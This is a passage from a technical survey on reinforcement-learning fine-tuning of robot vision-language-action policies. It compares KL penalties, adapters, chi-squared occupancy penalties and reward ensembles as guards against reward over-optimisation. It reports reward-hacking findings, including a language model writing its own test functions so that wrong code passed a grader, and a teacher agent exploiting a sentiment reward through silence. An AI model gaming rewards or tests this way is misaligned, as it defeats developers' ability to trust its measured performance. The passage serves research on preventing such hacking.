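Poyarkov and colleagues tested a KL penalty on OpenVLA, using the simulated task of putting a named object on a plate. PPO started from a model warmed up on a few demonstrations, but the reference policy for the penalty was a stronger one trained on 2,000. The penalty therefore pulled the learner towards a better policy instead of holding it near its starting point.

Training minimised

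$$-J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \beta(t)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big),$$

where $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's clipped objective and $\mathcal{B}$ a batch of observations. The coefficient $\beta(t)$ stayed at 0.6 for the first 100,000 environment steps, then fell in a straight line to zero at 300,000. For the remaining 700,000 of the million steps, the policy trained with PPO alone. The success rates were these:

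| Training | Steps | Training conditions | Outside them (average) | Changed positions and poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (the reference policy) | – | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| PPO started from the reference policy | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PPO with continued imitation | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
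| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

PPO with the penalty performed as well after one million steps as plain PPO did after two million. But plain PPO didn't use the 2,000 demonstrations, so PPO started from the reference policy is the fairer baseline. Against it, the penalty's lead shrinks from 18 points to 6 in training conditions and from 13 to 8 outside them. Most of the remaining lead comes from changed positions and poses. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a policy already fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder to adapt.

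The strength and schedule of the penalty also mattered. Starting the coefficient at 0.3 gave success rates of 0.82 in training conditions and 0.63 outside them. Starting it at 0.1 gave 0.68 and 0.52, which is worse than using no penalty. This may partly reflect chance, since each setting had only one or two training runs and it would be strange for a weak version of a helpful penalty to do harm. Keeping the coefficient at 0.6 throughout gave 0.86 and 0.75, so the policy did better when the penalty faded.

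The reward in every run came from the simulator, so the experiment shows only that a KL penalty can make learning from a correct reward more efficient. It doesn't test whether the penalty would stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward.

*MAGNIFIED* (2026) found a similar effect of penalty strength in a vehicle planner. A KL coefficient of 0.1 gave the lowest rates of collisions and of leaving the road, while 0.3 and 0.5 gave worse results. Removing the penalty also gave worse results, and it made the planner drive less like the humans it had learned from.

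### Who keeps the penalty

Current methods for fine-tuning VLAs differ in whether they penalise distance from the pretrained policy. Li and colleagues dropped the penalty from SimpleVLA-RL, following DAPO, a method for language models. They wanted more exploration and also wanted to save memory and time, because the penalty requires running a second, frozen model. For a policy with seven billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that model takes up about 14 GB.

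They also loosened the limit on each update, letting an action's probability rise by up to 28% instead of 20%, which added about 10 points to the success rate on LIBERO's long tasks. Their reward was the simulator's success check, so more exploration was unlikely to find false successes, though it did lead to shortcuts such as pushing the can.

πRL also has no term for distance from the pretrained policy, and relies on PPO's clipping. When Chen and colleagues saw the KL divergence they were monitoring rise steadily on LIBERO's long tasks, they lowered the learning rate over the course of training, which stopped the rise. They also froze the vision-language part of the model and trained only the 300 million parameters that generate actions. On tasks absent from training, the policy kept the skills it had from supervised fine-tuning. A KL penalty is evidently not always necessary to prevent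 forgetting.

In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) kept the KL penalty, with the new policy as its first argument, in a version of GRPO for OpenVLA. They give no reason for this and did not test the method without the penalty, so their results don't show whether it helped. Their final objective leaves out PPO's clipping, so the penalty is the only explicit restraint on the policy. The reward came from code that a language model wrote for each task to score it in stages.

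When the reward is exact, it is reasonable to drop the penalty as long as the policy doesn't forget. When training relies on learned models, there is a different reason to keep it. In *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) propose keeping a VLA close to its pretrained behaviour specifically so that it cannot exploit errors in a world model. This is a concept paper, and they have not yet run the experiment.

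### Continued imitation

Developers can also keep training on demonstrations during reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with its agent in the simulated house. Mathematically, this is close to a KL penalty. For a policy that outputs action tokens, the behaviour-cloning loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{demo}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big) + \text{constant},$$

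where $p_{\text{demo}}$ describes what the demonstrators do. The average covers situations in the recordings instead of those the policy now reaches. Continued imitation can therefore protect a skill that the policy has temporarily stopped using, provided that the demonstrations include it.

In the OpenVLA experiment, continued imitation did slightly worse than the KL penalty. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a reference policy provides more information than a demonstration, since it gives probabilities for all actions instead of showing only one. It can also give these probabilities in situations that no demonstrator encountered.

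The policy can also imitate its own attempts. *VLAW* (2026) trains the VLA to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. The weights come from applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to single actions. Because imitation losses also exist for flow policies, this approach can approximate a KL constraint without computing action probabilities.

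### Small adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. A rank-32 adapter for a VLA with seven billion parameters has about 100 million parameters.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a VLA on one LIBERO task after another with GRPO, without returning to earlier tasks. They measured forgetting as the drop in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points. Before this training, the VLA succeeded on 56.9% of attempts at the training tasks and 51.5% at tasks it would never practise. The results afterwards were these:

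| Training | Success on training tasks | Forgetting | Success on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a policy of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning, the adapter and the size of the model all seem to be necessary to limit forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstrated action, however unlikely it was before. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the policy already samples, so it tends to change the policy gradually. Large models can also change in more ways without interfering with old skills. By one measure, updates to the small policy interfered with pretrained knowledge about eight times as much as updates to the large one.

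The adapter's low rank does not fully explain the protection. An adapter with a much higher rank, 512, changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full fine-tuning did, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Its changes were about a tenth as large overall and much more evenly spread across layers. For diffusion-based policies, Hu and colleagues often needed tighter limits, such as a lower rank.

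With LoRA in place, extra protection against forgetting mostly slowed learning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, cut success on the training tasks from 81.2% to 66.1% without reducing forgetting. Hu and colleagues did not measure the effect of adding a KL penalty, but it could similarly reduce success on the training tasks where forgetting is already rare.

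### Steering a frozen policy

DSRL, from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), goes further and leaves every pretrained weight unchanged. It treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so reinforcement learning trains only a second, smaller policy, which chooses the starting noise for each situation. Training doesn't need the probability of the final action. It also can't erase pretrained skills, because developers can recover the original policy by choosing the starting noise at random again.

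The steering policy can still change a lot during training. *OGPO* (2026) tests a variant that adds an imitation loss on successful attempts, so continued imitation can also be used when the main network is frozen.

DSRL is harder to use when a policy outputs long chunks of actions, because the noise then has many dimensions. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails when applied directly to the larger action spaces of VLAs. The usual workaround repeats the same noise for every action in a chunk, although the network learned from noise that varied within the chunk. The paper's alternative is to search for one noise vector that works well and use it in every situation, which requires no extra network.

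## Whether KL penalties prevent reward over-optimisation

The VPT and OpenVLA experiments can't show whether a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting a learned reward, because neither used one. Many developers expect it to, and Aouad and colleagues call a preset limit on divergence the consensus recipe against over-optimisation. The case for it has three steps:

1. A reward model is most accurate on rollouts like those in its training data.
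2. The reference policy produces such rollouts.
3. A policy kept close to the reference policy produces mostly similar rollouts, so the reward model scores them accurately too.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the KL penalty in language-model training. Each of the three steps is partly true but weaker for robots.

### Accuracy near the training data

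*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) states the first step precisely. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, then on that behaviour its scores have a correlation of at least $1-\epsilon$ with the true reward. In the earlier drawer example, opening the right drawer scores 0.7, the wrong one 0.6 and neither 0.1. If the true reward is 1 for the right drawer and 0 otherwise, $\epsilon$ is 0.38, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.62, and the actual correlation is 0.82.

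Optimising this well-correlated score at $\beta = 0.2$ still doubled the share of wrong-drawer rollouts. A score can correlate well over all rollouts and still have large errors on one kind, which may already be common before fine-tuning. The wrong-object failures that Luo and colleagues studied came from the starting policy, where the KL divergence is zero, and Robometer barely distinguished them from successes.

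*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the reweighting formula of Korbak and colleagues does not protect against a reward that wrongly ranks two outcomes equally likely under the reference policy. Suppose a robot's reference policy stacks the correct cube and a decoy equally often, and the reward is 0.55 for the cube and 0.67 for the decoy, as in one of Luo and colleagues' arrangements. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula makes the decoy 3.3 times as common as the correct cube.

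The second step depends on which agents collected the reward model's training data. DeepMind trained the reward model for its simulated house on episodes from the cloned agent that it then fine-tuned, so the step held in the first round. RoboReward and Robometer learned mostly from recordings of other robots, many of them successful demonstrations. A developer who applies either model to a new policy, with a new camera and table, has no particular reason to expect it to be accurate near that policy. Training the reward model on a few hundred labelled rollouts from the reference policy would do more to make the second step true than any choice of penalty.

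### A penalty compared with stopping early

Even when the first two steps hold, a KL penalty may do no more than end training sooner. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in a language-model experiment, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They plotted the gold score, which stood in for the true reward, against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it.

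In the earlier worked example of their formula, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats. The right penalty would hold the policy there, but saving a copy of the unpenalised policy as it passed that point would work just as well. Either way, developers have to measure the true outcome to find the peak.

The proxy score was higher at any given KL distance with the penalty than without it. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages changes that add divergence without raising the proxy score. The gold score did not rise with the proxy score, so the gap between them widened, and a developer watching only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping.

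Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. They also found that PPO's built-in constraint on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

Other language-model results are more favourable to the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned the strength of each method separately and found that training with a KL penalty worked fairly well, while training without any restraint usually improved only modestly on the initial policy. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one sometimes worked better. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' curve, because stopping a run at a well-chosen distance would also beat letting it go too far.

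*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows the drawback of stopping early more clearly. It trained a language model on coding tasks with a grader that the model could cheat. Without a penalty, up to 49.8% of answers contained a wrong solution and a test function that the model had written to pass it. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also prevented most of the useful learning, keeping accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

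In robotics, Luo and colleagues' drawer policy had more wrong-object failures from the first measurement onwards, so there was no early peak in performance on that measure at which to stop training.

### Errors large enough to defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability that $X$ exceeds $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

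If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with as high an average proxy reward as one likes and as small a KL divergence as one likes. To build one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of rollouts that score above it to $c/t$. Those rollouts add at least about $c$ to the average, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

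Suppose $c = 10$ and the tail is heavy, with $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$. At a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gains about 10 in score by changing 1% of its rollouts, and its KL divergence from the pretrained policy is 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it achieves the same gain by changing one rollout in 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are all error, the true value hardly changes. With a light tail, $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

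Most robot rewards can't behave this way. If a score always lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise it by at most about 0.012. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so their theorem doesn't apply to a single success probability from Robometer or a single grade from RoboReward. The version of the theorem for trained policies also assumes that actions fully determine the result, which is true of text but seldom of robots.

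Some embodied rewards are less tightly bounded. A preference model's score, such as the utility in DeepMind's simulated house, has no built-in maximum. Scores can also add up over many steps. If a robot earns between 0 and 1 at each of 300 steps, its total can reach 300, and Pinsker's inequality allows the average total to rise by 21 points with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. A few rollouts in which the reward model is wrong at every step could therefore add a lot to the average.

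Clipping the reward removes extreme values but can add a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that no longer has an incentive to avoid huge losses once its reward has a floor. Similarly, if a robot's score has a floor of 0, a rollout that breaks a glass scores no lower than one in which the arm never moves.

Available measurements suggest that extreme errors are not the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open language reward models looked light-tailed on text from a chat model. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.026 in average reward.

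Light-tailed errors alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but their proof assumes that true value is unbounded and that the error is independent of it. In their counterexample without independence, the proxy reward is accurate for very good and very bad outcomes but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores then come overwhelmingly from mediocre outcomes, so selecting for high scores yields average quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

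This applies fairly well to robots, because their reward models' errors cluster on near misses, such as a toy held just above the towel, where the image looks almost like success.

### Small changes in actions that lead to different states

The third step assumes that similar actions lead to similar rollouts, which is often untrue for a robot. Suppose a gripper approaches a cabinet over 50 steps. The instruction names the lower drawer, whose handle is straight ahead, and there is another handle 15 cm above it. At each step, the gripper's vertical movement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If nothing corrects this variation, the gripper's final height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, and the gripper finishes nearer the upper handle in 14% of rollouts.

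Fine-tuning now raises each movement by 3 mm on average. The divergence per step is $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$ nats, and someone watching a single step could hardly see the difference. Over 50 steps the 3 mm shifts add up to 15 cm, so the gripper finishes nearer the upper handle in 86% of rollouts.

If fine-tuning instead raises every odd-numbered movement by 3 mm and lowers every even-numbered one by 3 mm, the gripper wobbles slightly and ends up where it did before fine-tuning. Both changes have the same divergence, 0.045 nats per step and 2.25 nats in total, so a KL penalty on actions is the same for both. A real policy would use its camera to correct some drift, but a policy that has learned to prefer the upper drawer would correct towards the wrong handle.

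Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose limiting the change in where the policy goes. They compare occupancy measures, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. Their measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the occupancy measures of the new and reference policies. It grows in proportion to how overrepresented a state has become, whereas KL divergence grows only with the logarithm. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$ under the reference policy, then

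$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The proxy gain has to outweigh a charge that rises with distance and falls as the correlation improves.

The drawer example illustrates the bound if we treat each whole rollout as a single action. In one version, all wrong-drawer rollouts score 0.6; in the other, half score 0.9 and half score 0.3.

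| | Always 0.6, $\beta = 0.2$ | Split scores, $\beta = 0.2$ | Split scores, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.76 | 1.02 | 2.65 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.7 | 3.0 | 16.4 |
| Lowest change in success that the bound allows (points) | +27 | +25 | −18 |
| Actual change in success (points) | +48 | +33 | −13 |

The bound guarantees an improvement in the first two cases but not in the third, where success collapses. However, the guarantee covers only what the true reward measures. Wrong-drawer rollouts became at least twice as common in both of the first two cases, and a true reward that records only success doesn't reflect this. To use the bound, developers must also label enough of the reference policy's rollouts to estimate $r$.

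Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any penalty based only on action probabilities, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. In the task they construct, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance. If the chance is 1%, doubling it adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step, but the policy spends much more of its time in the bad state.

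This difficulty largely does not arise for language models. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, so the KL divergence between actions equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. A robot can reach the same drawer by many routes, and chance affects where it ends up, so the two divergences can differ. The success of KL penalties on language models is therefore weak evidence that they will work on robots.

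### The control experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on four control tasks with hand-written proxies. In the traffic task, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles, although the true aim is short journeys. Without a penalty, a car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, which lets motorway traffic go faster. In the glucose task, an insulin controller's proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. The pandemic task's proxy omits the political damage restrictions cause. In a small grid world, a robot is meant to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

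In the first three tasks, PPO started from the reference policy, which was trained by behaviour cloning, as in the two-stage training of robots. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
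| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in every task, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did so by leaving the policy about as good as before training. In the glucose task, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose far outside the healthy range, so a penalty on actions could prevent this only by blocking nearly all change to the policy. Training with the chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

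These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which developers normally can't do. Even so, a chi-squared penalty on visited states alone barely improved on the reference policy in the traffic task, and no penalty came close to matching training on the true reward in the pandemic task. On a language task, where the two ways of measuring distance coincide, the policy scored 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty.

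The method is harder to apply to a robot with cameras. Nobody can compute the occupancy measures directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the new policy's states from the reference policy's. Each round of training needs as many fresh rollouts from the reference policy as from the new one, which would double the rollout time on a real robot. The network might also respond to harmless differences in the images, such as a change in lighting. None of the four tasks used camera images or a learned reward model.

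### Behaviour that an imitator can't rule out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the use of an imitator as the reference policy. Developers trust the demonstrators, but the KL penalty measures distance from a network trained to imitate them. Suppose this clone matches the demonstrators except that it opens the wrong drawer in 1% of rollouts, which they never do. KL(demonstrators ‖ clone) is then only 0.01 nats. A fine-tuned policy that behaves exactly like the clone incurs no KL penalty, but KL(policy ‖ demonstrators) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the demonstrators never do.

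Their main argument concerns situations that the demonstrations don't cover:

1. A careful imitator in a new situation can't be sure what the demonstrators would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common. The KL divergence stays moderate because the imitator had not ruled them out.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
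4. An imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour an especially high probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every computable explanation of its data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. One such explanation is that the demonstrators behave normally until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, this fits the data as well as the ordinary explanation that they always behave normally. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the explanation that includes it has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. A policy that makes the switch then has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about $20 \ln 2 \approx 14$ nats, however long it runs.

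More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For a household robot, such an event might be its first encounter with a new kind of cupboard.

A KL budget of 2 or 3 nats for a whole rollout would still exclude a switch that needed all 14 nats. Real clones may assign much more probability to such behaviour than the ideal predictor does, so Cohen and colleagues tested one. They used the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a small model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

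They first tried an ordinary fixed penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original Mixtral model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the same pattern appeared less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat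 agent's in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do what the reference policy does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from the human writers than from Mixtral. When they lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but silence was just as common with 10 nats and more common with 20. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence.

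The experiment supports the first, second and fourth steps. It doesn't test the third, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The reward was also crude. For robots, the analogous risk is a repetitive movement, such as hovering or nudging an object back and forth, that the clone continues once it has started. If this movement also scores highly, the agent could adopt it with little additional KL penalty.

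Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative imitator that keeps several plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns it. If one of those explanations is correct, any action that the demonstrators would never take has probability zero, so a policy with a finite KL budget cannot take it. When the explanations disagree, the action probabilities sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

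### How much a limit guarantees

A limit on the total KL divergence of a rollout does guarantee one thing, whatever the reward model's errors. It caps how common any behaviour can become, given how often the reference policy shows it:

| Frequency under the reference policy | Highest frequency within 0.1 nats | Highest frequency within 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% |
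| 10% | 26% | 69% |

A KL penalty also caps the divergence from the reference policy if the score for a whole rollout lies between 0 and 1. A new policy does better than the reference on the penalised objective only if its gain in score exceeds $\beta$ times the divergence. The gain is at most 1, so the divergence stays below $1/\beta$. Keeping it below 1 nat this way requires $\beta = 1$, and at that setting success in the drawer example rose only from 20% to 30%.

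Developers can therefore use a KL limit to keep a policy from collapsing into behaviour that it almost never showed before fine-tuning, as the KL penalty on actions did in all four control tasks. The limit has to apply to the whole rollout, because a per-step limit that looked strict still allowed the gripper to change drawers. Even a limit of 1 nat over the whole rollout allows the probability of an accident to rise from one in a million to 9.5%, so the limit has to be stricter if that risk would be intolerable.

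A KL penalty offers much less protection against a mistake the reference policy already makes than against a new one. If the robot opens the wrong drawer in 10% of rollouts, a KL limit of 0.1 nats would still let that rise to 26%. Whether it does depends on the reward model, so developers still need to run Luo and colleagues' check on the pretrained policy's failures before fine-tuning starts.

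## Reward ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards a reward model's mistakes but doesn't correct them. A reward ensemble is meant to reduce those mistakes. Developers train several reward models, score each rollout with all of them and combine the scores into one reward. When the scores differ, at least one is wrong, so a cautious developer can lower the reward for that rollout.

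### Combining several scores

For $k$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, three common rules are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The first is the mean and the second the minimum. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the variance of the scores multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The table applies them to three invented rollouts, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

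| Rollout | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that fools one model | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Success that one model doubts | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Failure that fools all three | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first model alone gives the first failure and the success the same score. All three rules separate them, because the other two models don't make the same error. But the last failure, which all three models overrate, scores higher than the success under every rule. Taking the minimum makes this worse, because it lowers the success to 0.50 and leaves the failure at 0.80.

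The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. In the first row, the penalty takes only 0.04 off a mean of 0.5. If every score were ten times as large, the mean would be 5 and the penalty 4. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* by subtracting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores. They also had to make their models' scores comparable, because adding a constant to all of a preference model's scores doesn't change their meaning. Their training objective therefore pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

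A stricter rule gives no reward when disagreement passes a threshold. Gadot, Gal and colleagues (2025) used it in *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* to train a language model that assembles image-generation pipelines. With the reward that Liang and colleagues used for the bowl task, this rule would give a robot a reason to seek out situations on which the models disagree. Each step before success earns −1 plus a progress score between 0 and 1, so zero is the most that such a step can earn.

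### Ensembles against a gold reward model

The most favourable evidence comes from language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five proxy reward models. A gold-standard reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the rate of disagreement among human raters. The five proxies learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

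In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and about 75% higher when the labels included flipped ones. The gold score never started to fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the disagreement penalty. It did start to fall with the mean when the labels were noisy, because one proxy with a large enough error can still raise the average.

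Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy considerably. Combining a cautious rule with a small KL penalty therefore let the policy keep more of its useful changes than a strong KL penalty did.

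Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO on the noisy labels. Disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was the mean of the proxies' scores, but only by about 20% when the reward also included a penalty for disagreement. The policy trained on the mean was evidently drifting towards answers that some proxies scored too highly. Ensembles of four and five proxies did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

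This set-up suits ensembles because the noise in the labels is random. Separately trained models fit random noise in different ways, so their errors partly cancel out. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If the camera angle leads raters to prefer a false grasp, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the reward data. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

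The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data but disagreed on optimised answers. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers.

On Reddit summarisation, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the best-of-$n$ answer beat the original policy's, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 85.3% when selecting with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members came from one pretraining run, and 90% with members from five runs. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members, and the mean did about as well as any other rule.

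With reinforcement learning, the scores from the larger model sometimes fell while the training objective kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from different pretraining runs, where it happened only at the smallest model size. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When a separate language model not trained on those data judged the same policies, its judgements showed more decline.

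Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some faults. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case all five reward models scored the change as an improvement, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

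A standard formula shows how much a shared error matters. If each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and independent errors, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.09. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce it only to 0.15, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.14. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the result of training on the true reward if the errors are unbiased, but reward hacking remains if the models share errors.

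### When disagreement gives no warning

More recent language-model experiments measured how much extra training an ensemble allows. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter policy on several kinds of reward, using eight-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's, and the policy won 14.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning.

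| Reward | Training steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
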